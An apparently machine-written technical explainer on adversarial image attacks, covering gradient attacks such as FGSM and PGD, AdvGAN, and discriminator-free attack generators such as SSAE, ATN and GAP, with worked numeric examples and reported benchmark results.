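# Adversarial images made in one pass without a discriminator: saliency-guided auto-encoders

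## Adversarial images, gradient attacks and one-pass generators

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the same thing. The classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs almost imperceptibly, and AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich.

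Most attacks compute a separate change for each picture. They use the gradient of the classifier's loss, which shows which way to change each pixel to make the classifier's answer worse. A generator is a network that the attacker trains once and can then use to turn any picture into an adversarial one in a single forward pass. The Symmetric Saliency-based Auto-Encoder (SSAE), which Lu and colleagues published in 2021, is a generator. Gradient attacks and generators try to solve the same maximisation problem.

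### The attack as a maximisation

Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the image and $y$ its true label. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the probability of $y$ falls; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$, the change added to the image, that makes the loss as large as possible within a limit:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

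The L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. A common budget is 16/255, which *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses throughout a survey and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. An ordinary digital image stores red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value move up or down by at most 16 levels. A pixel with the values (120, 60, 200) can end up anywhere between (104, 44, 184) and (136, 76, 216). The budget does not limit how many values change, so an attack may move all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by the full 16 levels.

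In practice, there is also a lower limit on the size of a perturbation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that 8-bit storage discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a very faint perturbation may vanish when the attacker saves the file.

Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label they wanted and searched for the smallest change that produced it, using a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS. This finds very small perturbations but requires a long search for each image. Fixing the budget and maximising the loss allows a method that needs much less computation.

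### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss by its straight-line approximation around $x$. If $g = \nabla_x L(f(x), y)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$, the sum over all pixels of gradient times change. Under an L-infinity budget each pixel moves independently, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

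$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

A toy classifier takes an image of two grey pixels, computes $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 20$, and answers "cat" when $s$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. For pixel values of 100 and 150, $s = 20$, so it answers "cat", which we assume is correct. Lowering $s$ raises the loss, so the gradient of the loss is negative for pixel 1 and positive for pixel 2. With a budget of 16 levels per pixel, FGSM changes the image to (84, 166), which makes $s = -60$ and flips the answer to "dog". The direction of the change is important, because adding 16 to both pixels would use the same budget but raise $s$ to 36, and the answer would still be "cat".

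FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one, and often a good enough approximation for a deep network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale and got error rates of 99.9% on a shallow classifier and 89.4% on a deeper "maxout" network. That budget is about 64 grey levels, four times the 16 commonly used for photographs. They justify it on the ground that MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and people can still read the digits easily.

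When the loss curves, one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool for studying this maximisation, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient before each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

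The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection: any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value goes back to the edge of the budget. (The name has "descent" in it because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

A second two-pixel example shows both features. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the changes to the pixels, and let the loss be $20 - 2d_1 - (d_2 - 6)^2/4$, a made-up function that keeps rising as pixel 1 gets darker but peaks when pixel 2 is 6 levels brighter. The unchanged image has a loss of 11. FGSM with a budget of 16 jumps to (−16, +16), well past the peak for pixel 2, where the loss is 27. PGD with steps of 8 goes first to (−8, +8), where the loss is 35. The gradient for pixel 2 has now changed sign, so the next step leads to (−16, 0) and a loss of 43. One more step would give (−24, +8), but the projection pulls −24 back to −16,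 and at (−16, +8) the loss is 51. The highest loss possible within the budget is 52.

PGD is not guaranteed to get this close on a real network, where the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of five images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated higher peaks that such attacks miss. Their evidence comes from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, so it is not conclusive for larger images. It is still the main reason to use PGD as the benchmark for any attack on a model whose gradients the attacker has.

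### Access, targets and transfer

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label $t$ in advance and lowers $L(f(x+\delta), t)$, so the step goes against the gradient instead of along it. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with face recognition in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the early attacks. In their example, impersonating a particular authorised person is a targeted attack, while avoiding recognition is an untargeted attack and is easier.

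Computing a gradient takes white-box access, which means that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. Someone who wants to fool a model without such access can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, one that the attacker does have, and submit the finished images to the unseen model. The success of those images there is called transfer. (Other attacks send many queries to the unseen model and use its answers, but transfer requires no contact with it beforehand.)

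Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images made for one network also fooled another, but much less often. They altered MNIST digits so that one small network misclassified all of them. A second network, with smaller hidden layers, misclassified 20.3% of the same images. When the images were made for the second network instead, the first misclassified 6.6%. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network.

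Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of attacked images that a model mislabels. For targeted attacks, a stricter measure is the share that receive the chosen label. The success rate also depends on which images are tested. If a model labels 80% of clean images correctly and the test includes both the correctly and incorrectly labelled ones, an attack that changes nothing scores 20%. Researchers therefore often test only on images that the model labels correctly before the attack.

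An attack that fools the surrogate more often can transfer worse to other networks. In the 2026 benchmark, the surrogate is ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and the test set has 1,000 photographs. FGSM fools ResNet-50 on 49.2% of them, and an iterative version with ten steps (PGD without the random start) fools it on 99.6%. On VGG-16, an unseen convolutional network, the single-step attack succeeds more often, at 54.6% against 36.5% for the ten-step version. Both do poorly on an unseen vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, at 11.9% and 7.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the iterative attack's weaker transfer to overfitting, in which the extra steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate. Any comparison therefore needs to report white-box success and transfer separately.

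### Moving the cost into training

PGD runs each image forward and backward through the classifier at every step, and it can't reuse that computation for the next image. Yuan and colleagues note that iterative attacks usually produce better adversarial examples than one-step attacks, but may be too slow for an attacker who needs results in real time. A generator can avoid this trade-off by doing the optimisation in advance.

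The objective is easiest to derive from one that Mądry and colleagues wrote down for another purpose. To train robust classifiers they average the per-image maximum over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

Here every image has a $\delta$ of its own. Now let a network $G$ with weights $\phi$ compute the perturbation from the image, and maximise over the weights:

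$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x+G_\phi(x)),\, y\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G_\phi(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } x$$

For each training batch, the generator produces a perturbation for every image. The attacker scales or clips each perturbation to the budget, adds it to the image and runs the result through the classifier, whose weights stay frozen. The attacker then backpropagates the loss through the classifier to the pixels and on into the generator, and updates the generator's weights to increase the loss. FGSM also uses this pixel gradient, but to change the image rather than a generator. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier. A new image needs one forward pass through $G$, with no gradient and, in the untargeted case, no label.

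Whether the generator saves computation depends on the number of images to be attacked. For example, if training takes ten passes over 50,000 images, it needs 500,000 forward-and-backward passes through the classifier, the same number that ten-step PGD needs to attack 50,000 images. The generator saves computation only beyond that number, when each further image takes almost none. Counting the generator's own computation would raise the threshold somewhat. Changing the classifier or the perturbation budget usually means training again, and so does changing the target label, unless the design takes the label as an input.

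A generator may not find the best perturbation for each image. Its output $G_\phi(x)$ is one of the perturbations that the budget allows, so its average loss on the classifier used in training cannot exceed the average of the true per-image maxima. The two averages could be equal only if the network reproduced the best perturbation for every image, including images outside the training set. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) studies this ideal mathematically. It describes a continuous counterpart of PGD, a flow along the projected gradient, and adds a push away from saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is not at a peak. A generator has to approximate the end point of such a flow without computing the steps along it.

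A good generator could still beat both PGD and FGSM despite this ceiling, because PGD does not reach the true maximum and FGSM often falls well short of it. The inequality also applies only to the classifier used in training. On an unseen model, a perturbation less closely fitted to the surrogate might even do better, as the single-step attack did on VGG-16.

Averaging the loss over images can also favor the worse of two attacks, whatever the capacity of the network. For example, a classifier with two labels errs when the cross-entropy loss exceeds about 0.69. On two images, a generator that reaches losses of 10 and 0.1 averages 5.05 but fools the classifier only once, while one that reaches 2 on both averages 2 and fools it twice. PGD does not have this problem, since a high loss on one image cannot make up for a low loss on another. Designers of generators can reduce it by choosing a loss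 that stops growing once the label is wrong.

### Generative adversarial networks

The early attack generators took much of their design from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method for producing realistic pictures. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image, and the discriminator $D$ takes an image and puts out the probability that it came from the real data. They play the game

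$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Each training round first updates the discriminator's weights so that it better distinguishes a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones. It then updates the generator's weights to make the discriminator err more, using the gradient passed back through $D$. Early on, $D$ classifies the crude generated images as fake with near certainty and the second term gives almost no gradient, so in practice the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead. In theory, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and $D$ outputs one half everywhere. The two networks have to improve at a similar pace, because if the generator gets too far ahead, it may collapse into producing nearly the same image for many different inputs.

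The word "adversarial" has different meanings in GANs and in adversarial attacks. In a GAN, the adversary is the discriminator, and the generator starts from noise. An attack generator instead starts from a photograph and changes it so that a classifier gets it wrong. AdvGAN combines the two by adding a discriminator to the attack objective so that the changed images look real, while SSAE uses no discriminator.

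### Scoring how alike two images are

Papers on generators often claim better-looking images, and they usually back the claim with two scores, for both of which higher means more alike. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the pixel values of the original and the changed image:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

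If every value changes by 5 levels, the MSE is 25, the ratio is 65,025/25 = 2,601, and the PSNR is about 34 decibels (dB). An FGSM image that uses a budget of 16 levels on every pixel has an MSE of 256 and a PSNR of about 24 dB. A difference in PSNR between two attacks with different budgets is therefore largely due to the budgets.

PSNR ignores where the changes lie and what pattern they form. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed the structural similarity index (SSIM) to take account of pattern. It slides a small window over both images and compares average brightness $\mu$, contrast (the standard deviation $\sigma$) and structure (the covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$):

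$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + C_2)}$$

The constants, about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat areas. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Brightening a flat patch of grey level 100 by 5 levels gives an SSIM of 0.999. Adding and subtracting 5 in a checkerboard pattern on the same patch gives the same PSNR, 34 dB, but the SSIM drops to about 0.70.

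Neither PSNR nor SSIM measures what people notice. In one demonstration from the 2004 paper, five distorted versions of a photograph of a boat all have an MSE of 210, and so the same PSNR of about 25 dB, while their SSIM ranges from 0.69 for heavy JPEG compression to 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness. A version with stretched contrast scores 0.92 although it visibly differs from the original. SSIM is meant to track quality, and a visible change need not spoil a picture. The human ratings behind SSIM came from viewers, mostly male college students, who graded 344 compressed images on a scale from bad to excellent. An adversarial perturbation is a different sort of distortion, and an attack needs a measure of whether viewers would notice it at all.

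## AdvGAN: a generator trained with a discriminator

PSNR and SSIM are fixed formulas that score an image after the attack. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) instead trained a second network, the discriminator $D$, alongside the generator $G$. In their attack, AdvGAN, $D$ learns to distinguish the changed image $x + G(x)$ from real images, while the classifier $f$ under attack stays fixed.

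### The three losses

AdvGAN is mainly a targeted attack, so the adversarial loss measures how far the classifier is from giving the chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell_f(x + G(x),\, t)\big]$$

The loss $\ell_f$ could be cross-entropy, but the experiments use the highest score that the classifier gives to any label other than $t$, minus the score for $t$, with a floor at zero. If "cat" scores 9 and the target "dog" scores 4, the loss is 5. Once "dog" leads, the loss is zero, and making the classifier more confident in "dog" doesn't reduce it further.

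The GAN loss has the same form as in an ordinary GAN, except that the generated image is a photograph plus a perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(x + G(x)))]$$

The real images come from the original class, so the discriminator compares an altered handwritten 3 with genuine 3s.

The hinge loss limits the size of the perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{hinge} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)\big]$$

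The L2 norm $\|G(x)\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the attacker chooses the bound $c$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing all of them by 0.3 gives a norm of 8.4, and changing 100 of them by 0.3 gives a norm of 3. With $c = 4$, the penalty is 4.4 for the larger perturbation and zero for the smaller one. This is a soft limit, since the generator can exceed $c$ if that lowers the other losses enough. To compare AdvGAN with other attacks, Xiao and colleagues also applied the same L-infinity limit to all of them, 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10.

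The full objective is a weighted sum, which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{hinge}$$

The case for including a discriminator is that norms don't measure how noticeable a perturbation is. A faint grid across a clear sky and the same grid over dense foliage have the same L2 and L-infinity norms, but people will notice the one in the sky much sooner. Real photographs rarely contain grids in the sky, so a discriminator can learn to penalise them.

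### One training step

*AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) adapted the three losses to face recognition and described the order of a training step. The step starts with a batch of perturbed images, as it does for any attack generator. These images go through both the discriminator and the classifier. The attacker updates the generator's weights with the gradient of all three losses together, then updates the discriminator to better separate the originals from the perturbed images.

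Xiao and colleagues call the attack "semi-whitebox" because the attacker uses the classifier's weights only during training. They report that AdvGAN, once trained, produced 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a method that optimises each image separately.

### Results from 2018

AdvGAN's success rate against the classifiers used in training was 98.3% on MNIST and 99.3% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was a Wide ResNet, a large convolutional network.

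Xiao and colleagues also tested larger images, using 100 of 299 by 299 pixels from a set compatible with ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. All 100 attacks on Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, succeeded with a random wrong target for each image and a budget of 0.01. They then showed online workers each original next to its adversarial version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The 50 workers made 500 choices and picked the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

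*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, overstates this result by describing the images as perceptually indistinguishable from real ones. Two images can look equally realistic and still visibly differ. The result also doesn't show that the discriminator made the images look realistic, because workers saw no images from a generator trained without one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the perturbation limit is about 2.6 of 255 levels, and a change that faint might have looked realistic whichever attack produced it.

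AdvGAN did much worse against classifiers defended by adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial images with the correct labels. Xiao and colleagues trained the generator on an undefended classifier and tested its images on defended versions of the same architecture. AdvGAN's success rates ranged from 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and from 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It still beat both FGSM and the slow optimisation method in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was an MNIST classifier trained with an iterative attack, on which FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%.

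They also entered a public challenge by Mądry and colleagues to attack a robust MNIST classifier. With access to its weights, AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93%, while PGD reduced it only to 93.66%. So a generator can beat PGD even on the classifier used in training.

### Attacking through a distilled copy

Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers whose weights they did not use. They submitted images to such a classifier $b$, recorded its outputs and trained a local network $f$ to reproduce them by minimising the cross-entropy between $f(x)$ and $b(x)$, a process called distillation. They then trained AdvGAN against $f$. This attack needs more access than a transfer attack on an unseen model because it queries $b$.

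In static distillation, the attacker trains the copy once, on ordinary images. The copy may then match $b$ on those images but not on adversarial ones, which were absent from its training. Dynamic distillation alternates between training the generator and discriminator against the current copy and retraining the copy on $b$'s outputs for both the original images and the new adversarial ones. When the generator exploits a weakness that only the copy has, the next retraining corrects it.

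| Classifier under attack | Success, static copy | Success, dynamic copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The local copy had the same architecture as model C, which may be why the static version did so well against it. On CIFAR-10 the static copy was nearly useless, so most of the success there came from the repeated queries. The paper's comparison on defended MNIST classifiers is uneven because AdvGAN with dynamic distillation used such queries, while FGSM and the optimisation method relied on transfer alone. AdvGAN reached 10.3% to 12.2%, and the other two stayed at or below 3.5%.

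### Whether the min-max game is unstable

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021), who introduced SSAE in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, argue that the min-max game between generator and discriminator is hard to make converge. They say it usually produces perturbations that are either visible or too weak to fool the classifier.

The general worry that GAN training may not converge is well founded. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to a GAN with two parameters. All the real data equal 0, the generator outputs a single value $\theta$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope $\psi$. With the simplest loss, $\psi\theta$, the generator changes $\theta$ to lower the loss and the discriminator changes $\psi$ to raise it. Both parameters should end at 0.

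Suppose that training starts at $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 0$ and updates both at once with a step size of 0.5. Over the first five steps, $\theta$ becomes 1, 0.75, 0.25, −0.44 and −1.19, so the generator ends up further from the real data than when it started. It overshoots because the slope is steep when $\theta$ gets close to 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates always spiral outwards in this example, whatever the step size, and that infinitely small steps circle the solution forever.

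They also analysed a remedy, a penalty on the discriminator's squared gradient at real images:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]$$

In the two-number example, the penalty is $\gamma\psi^2/2$, which pulls the slope back towards zero. With $\gamma = 2$ and everything else unchanged, $\theta$ starts at 1, takes the values 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31 and 0.19 over the next five steps, and keeps approaching 0. For GANs in general, they proved that training with the penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution. The penalty also let them train a generator on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Without it, training soon collapsed and the generator produced repetitive images.

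Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, found that training with $R_1$ alone can fail. On a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, it diverged early, as the discriminator's gradients on generated images exploded. Adding $R_2$, the same penalty on generated images, made training stable. The generator then produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds with the usual GAN loss, and all 1,000 with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. On pictures of faces, their model, R3GAN, also beat StyleGAN2, a leading face generator that depends on many training tricks, with an FID of 2.75 against 3.78. FID measures the distance between the statistics of real and generated images, so lower is better.

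The difficulty of training GANs is therefore no longer enough reason to reject discriminators, and the $R_1$ penalty was already available three years before SSAE. But the generators in both papers make pictures from noise, and an attack generator differs in ways that can make training easier or harder. AdvGAN starts from a photograph, so collapsing to one image for every input would incur a very large hinge loss. Xiao and colleagues note that the hinge loss can stabilise training, and they used a least-squares version of the GAN loss for the same reason. However, the convergence proof assumes that the generator can match the real data exactly, and AdvGAN's adversarial loss works against that match.

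In *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*, Merrigan and Smeaton (2021) used AdvGAN++, a variant of AdvGAN whose generator starts from the target network's features instead of pixels. They found the weights of the three losses difficult to tune and ran into large stability problems. Without the discriminator, they could raise the learning rate tenfold.

Lu and colleagues' own evidence is weaker. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AdvGAN left the accuracy of three of their five classifiers unchanged because it produced almost no perturbation. They take this as a sign of instability, but it could also be a stable result of badly chosen weights. An unchanged image has no hinge loss, and the discriminator can do no better than assign it a probability of one half. The generator's GAN loss is then lower by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, than for an image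 the discriminator confidently classifies as fake. If the adversarial loss on unchanged images is 8, and a perturbation within the bound $c$ can bring it to zero, then changing nothing is the better solution only when $\alpha$ exceeds about 11.5. So either the weights were far out of balance or training got stuck, and only the second explanation supports the objection. Comparing AdvGAN with SSAE cannot settle this, because SSAE also has different losses and a saliency mask.

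### Attacks with and without a discriminator

Lu and colleagues also object that a discriminator makes two images indistinguishable only in its own feature space, not to the human eye. They consider it redundant as long as the perturbation is tiny. Several researchers have removed the discriminator from an otherwise similar attack, which tests its effect better than comparing two different systems.

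Removing the discriminator reduced AdvGAN's own success rate. On MNIST, with the budget still at 0.3, the rate fell from 98.3% to 91.1% when Xiao and colleagues kept only the adversarial and hinge losses. It fell to 86.2% when they also replaced the hinge loss with a plain L2 penalty, which made the loss much like that of the adversarial transformation network (ATN), an earlier generator trained without a discriminator. Oddly, a loss meant to improve appearance also made the attack more effective, and they do not explain why. The discriminator may have helped training, or the weights on the remaining losses may have needed retuning.

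Merrigan and Smeaton found no such loss with faces. They trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, attacked the face recogniser FaceNet, and tested on a separate set of faces. With the same size limit, the success rate in their table is 0.98 with and without the discriminator (their text gives 0.96 with it). On a second recogniser not used in training, the success rate was 0.99 with the discriminator and 0.97 without. Removing the discriminator cut each pass over the training data from 20 minutes to 15. They conclude that the discriminator is an unnecessary burden when the aim is imperceptible noise.

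Two of their other results favour keeping the discriminator. After blurring, a simple defence, the success rate was 0.87 with the discriminator and 0.59 without it. Perhaps the discriminator favours smoother changes, which blurring removes less easily. When they loosened the size limit, the images made without a discriminator quickly got worse.

They also found that their trained discriminator gave a probability of about 0.5 to every image, altered or not, and inferred that it had not helped the generator learn to avoid detection. But in theory, a discriminator also outputs 0.5 for every image when GAN training succeeds, because the generator has learned to match real images. Distinguishing that case from a discriminator that never learned anything would require the discriminator's outputs during training, or a new discriminator trained on the finished images.

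When Deb and colleagues removed the GAN loss from AdvFaces, they saw unwanted artifacts in the faces. *AdvBiom* (2023) reports the same for a similar attack on biometric systems. Deb and colleagues show only example pictures, without scores, so it is hard to judge how large or common the effect is. The discriminator's design also matters. *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking* (2020) describes an attack on systems that match pedestrians across cameras. Replacing its multi-stage discriminator with PatchGAN, a common type that judges an image patch by patch, made the attack clearly less effective.

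The sharpest contrast comes from text. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) reports that removing the discriminators slightly raised the success rate on two sets of reviews, from 90.2% to 94.1% and from 93.9% to 94.3%, but cut the validity of the texts from 75% to 15% and from 73% to 12%. The easiest way to get a positive review classified as negative is to insert words such as "bad", which really do make the review more negative. Images with a small pixel budget largely avoid this problem, because changing a few grey levels can't turn a cat into a dog. The discriminator is therefore less useful there, and its value should grow with the budget, as it did in Merrigan and Smeaton's looser settings.

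Lu and colleagues are right that a discriminator does not match human vision. It is a neural network that fails to detect some perturbations, and training rewards the generator for producing them. Their paper shows an AdvGAN image with conspicuous circular noise. But a pixel limit does not match human vision either, and neither does SSIM, one of the scores they use to compare the two attacks. A direct test would be to show people images from the same generator trained with and without a discriminator, with a pixel limit high enough for the perturbation to be visible.

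## Generators held by a size limit alone: ATN and GAP

At least two attack generators without a discriminator are older than AdvGAN. Baluja and Fischer (2017) introduced the adversarial transformation network (ATN) in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, ten months before AdvGAN, and mentioned a discriminator only as an idea for future work. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) tried adding one to their attack, GAP, in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* and got worse results. Lu and colleagues count the missing discriminator among SSAE's main contributions and describe most earlier attack generators as GAN-based. They cite neither of these papers, although they include GAP in their comparison on person re-identification.

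### ATN's loss and its two forms

An ATN is a network $g$ that turns an image $x$ into an adversarial image $x' = g(x)$. Baluja and Fischer concentrate on targeted attacks and train a separate network for each target label $t$. The loss for one image has two terms:

$$\beta\, L_2(x', x) + L_2\big(f(x'),\, r(f(x), t)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the new image is from the original. The second compares the classifier's output on the new image with an edited copy of its output on the original. The editing function $r$ sets the target class's probability to $\alpha$ times the highest one, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

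Suppose the classifier gives an image of a 3 the probabilities 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7". If the target is "7" and $\alpha$ is 1.5, the value used in the experiments, the value for "7" rises to 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. Dividing by the new total of 1.95 gives 0.54 for "7", 0.36 for "3" and 0.10 for "8". The generator therefore has to put "7" first but keep the other labels in their old order. Baluja and Fischer chose this over requiring a probability of 1 for "7" because they expected it to need smaller changes to the image. Training uses the classifier's outputs instead of true labels.

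ATNs come in two forms. A perturbation ATN computes a change, adds it to the original image and passes the sum through a function that keeps pixel values in the valid range. An adversarial auto-encoder reconstructs the whole image from compressed features, so it has to learn to copy the original as well as to fool the classifier.

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer tested three auto-encoder designs with three values of $\beta$. With the largest, 0.01, the classifier gave the chosen label to between 62% and 69% of the images, depending on the design. With the smallest, 0.001, the range was 89% to 96%, but the digits were less faithful to the originals. The reordering worked well, with the original label ranked second in at least 91% of successful attacks.

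For ImageNet, Baluja and Fischer attacked Inception ResNet v2, a strong classifier at the time, with four target labels and 1,000 test images. The three auto-encoders succeeded on 57% to 92% of the images. The two perturbation networks reached 43% to 86% for binoculars, soccer ball and zebra, but almost never produced the label "volcano" (0.2% and 0.0%), which is surprising because the training settings had been chosen using volcano alone. All the networks shared those settings and trained on only a tenth of the dataset, so the failure may not reflect a general weakness of perturbation networks.

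The two forms also put their changes in different places. The auto-encoders blurred fine detail across the image and often made their larger changes in busy regions. In one picture of a dog, they hardly changed the sky but altered the edges of the face. Baluja and Fischer suggest that the auto-encoders could not copy sharp edges exactly, so changes there added little to an already large distance from the original image. The perturbation networks added nearly the same pattern to every image, along the edges or in a corner. One of them put part of a ghostly soccer ball in the lower left of every picture.

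The loss does not cap the change to any single image. A larger $\beta$ penalizes changes more heavily on average, but the generator can still alter one image heavily if that fools the classifier. Poursaeed and colleagues object that such a perturbation may be noticeable when the attacker uses the generator on a new image.

### How GAP enforces the budget

GAP builds the limit into the computation. Each training step for an image $x$ runs as follows:

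1. The generator, an auto-encoder in most of the experiments, outputs a raw perturbation $G(x)$.
2. A rescaling step multiplies the whole output by one number, so that its norm is at most the budget $\varepsilon$:
$$\delta = G(x) \cdot \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|G(x)\|}\right)$$
3. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the image and clips the sum to the range of valid pixel values.
4. As with any attack generator, the attacker runs the result through the frozen classifier and uses the gradient of the loss to update the generator.

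For example, let the raw output have a peak of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, and let the budget be 10/255, or about 0.039. The factor is then 0.039/0.5, or about 0.078, and every value in the perturbation shrinks by it:

| Pixel | Original level | Raw output | Change after rescaling | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 250 | +0.50 | +10 levels | 255 (clipped from 260) |
| Fur | 120 | −0.20 | −4 levels | 116 |
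| Grass | 60 | +0.05 | +1 level | 61 |

The clipping in step 3 can only bring a pixel closer to its original value, so the perturbation stays within the budget. If the raw output already fits the budget, the factor is 1 and scaling leaves it unchanged.

Projection, as in PGD, instead clips each value separately. The three raw outputs above correspond to about +128, −51 and +13 levels, so projection would turn them into +10, −10 and +10. Rescaling keeps their proportions, but it makes every pixel depend on the largest one. If the sky pixel had a raw output of 5, the other two changes would shrink another tenfold and round to zero when the image is stored in 8 bits. With rescaling, a generator therefore uses its budget best when its outputs are similar in size. Like projection, SSAE limits each value separately.

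For untargeted attacks, GAP minimises $-\log H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label. The logarithm makes further gains on an already fooled image count for less. In the earlier example, the average logarithm is 0 for the generator with losses of 10 and 0.1, and 0.69 for the generator with a loss of 2 on both images. The second generator, which fools the classifier twice, therefore does better under this objective, provided that the attacker takes the logarithm for each image before averaging. Poursaeed and colleagues got similar results by targeting the classifier's least likely label.

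### One perturbation for all images

GAP also has a universal form, in which a single perturbation serves every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, defined such a perturbation $v$ by two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_x\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the classifier's label for $x$, $\xi$ is the budget, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which the attack may fail (not a perturbation, as elsewhere). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built $v$ by going through a set of images and skipping those that the current $v$ already fooled. For each of the others, their algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds it to $v$ and projects the result back onto the budget. They used 10,000 images, but a $v$ built from only 500 still fooled GoogLeNet,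 a convolutional classifier, on more than 30% of new images.

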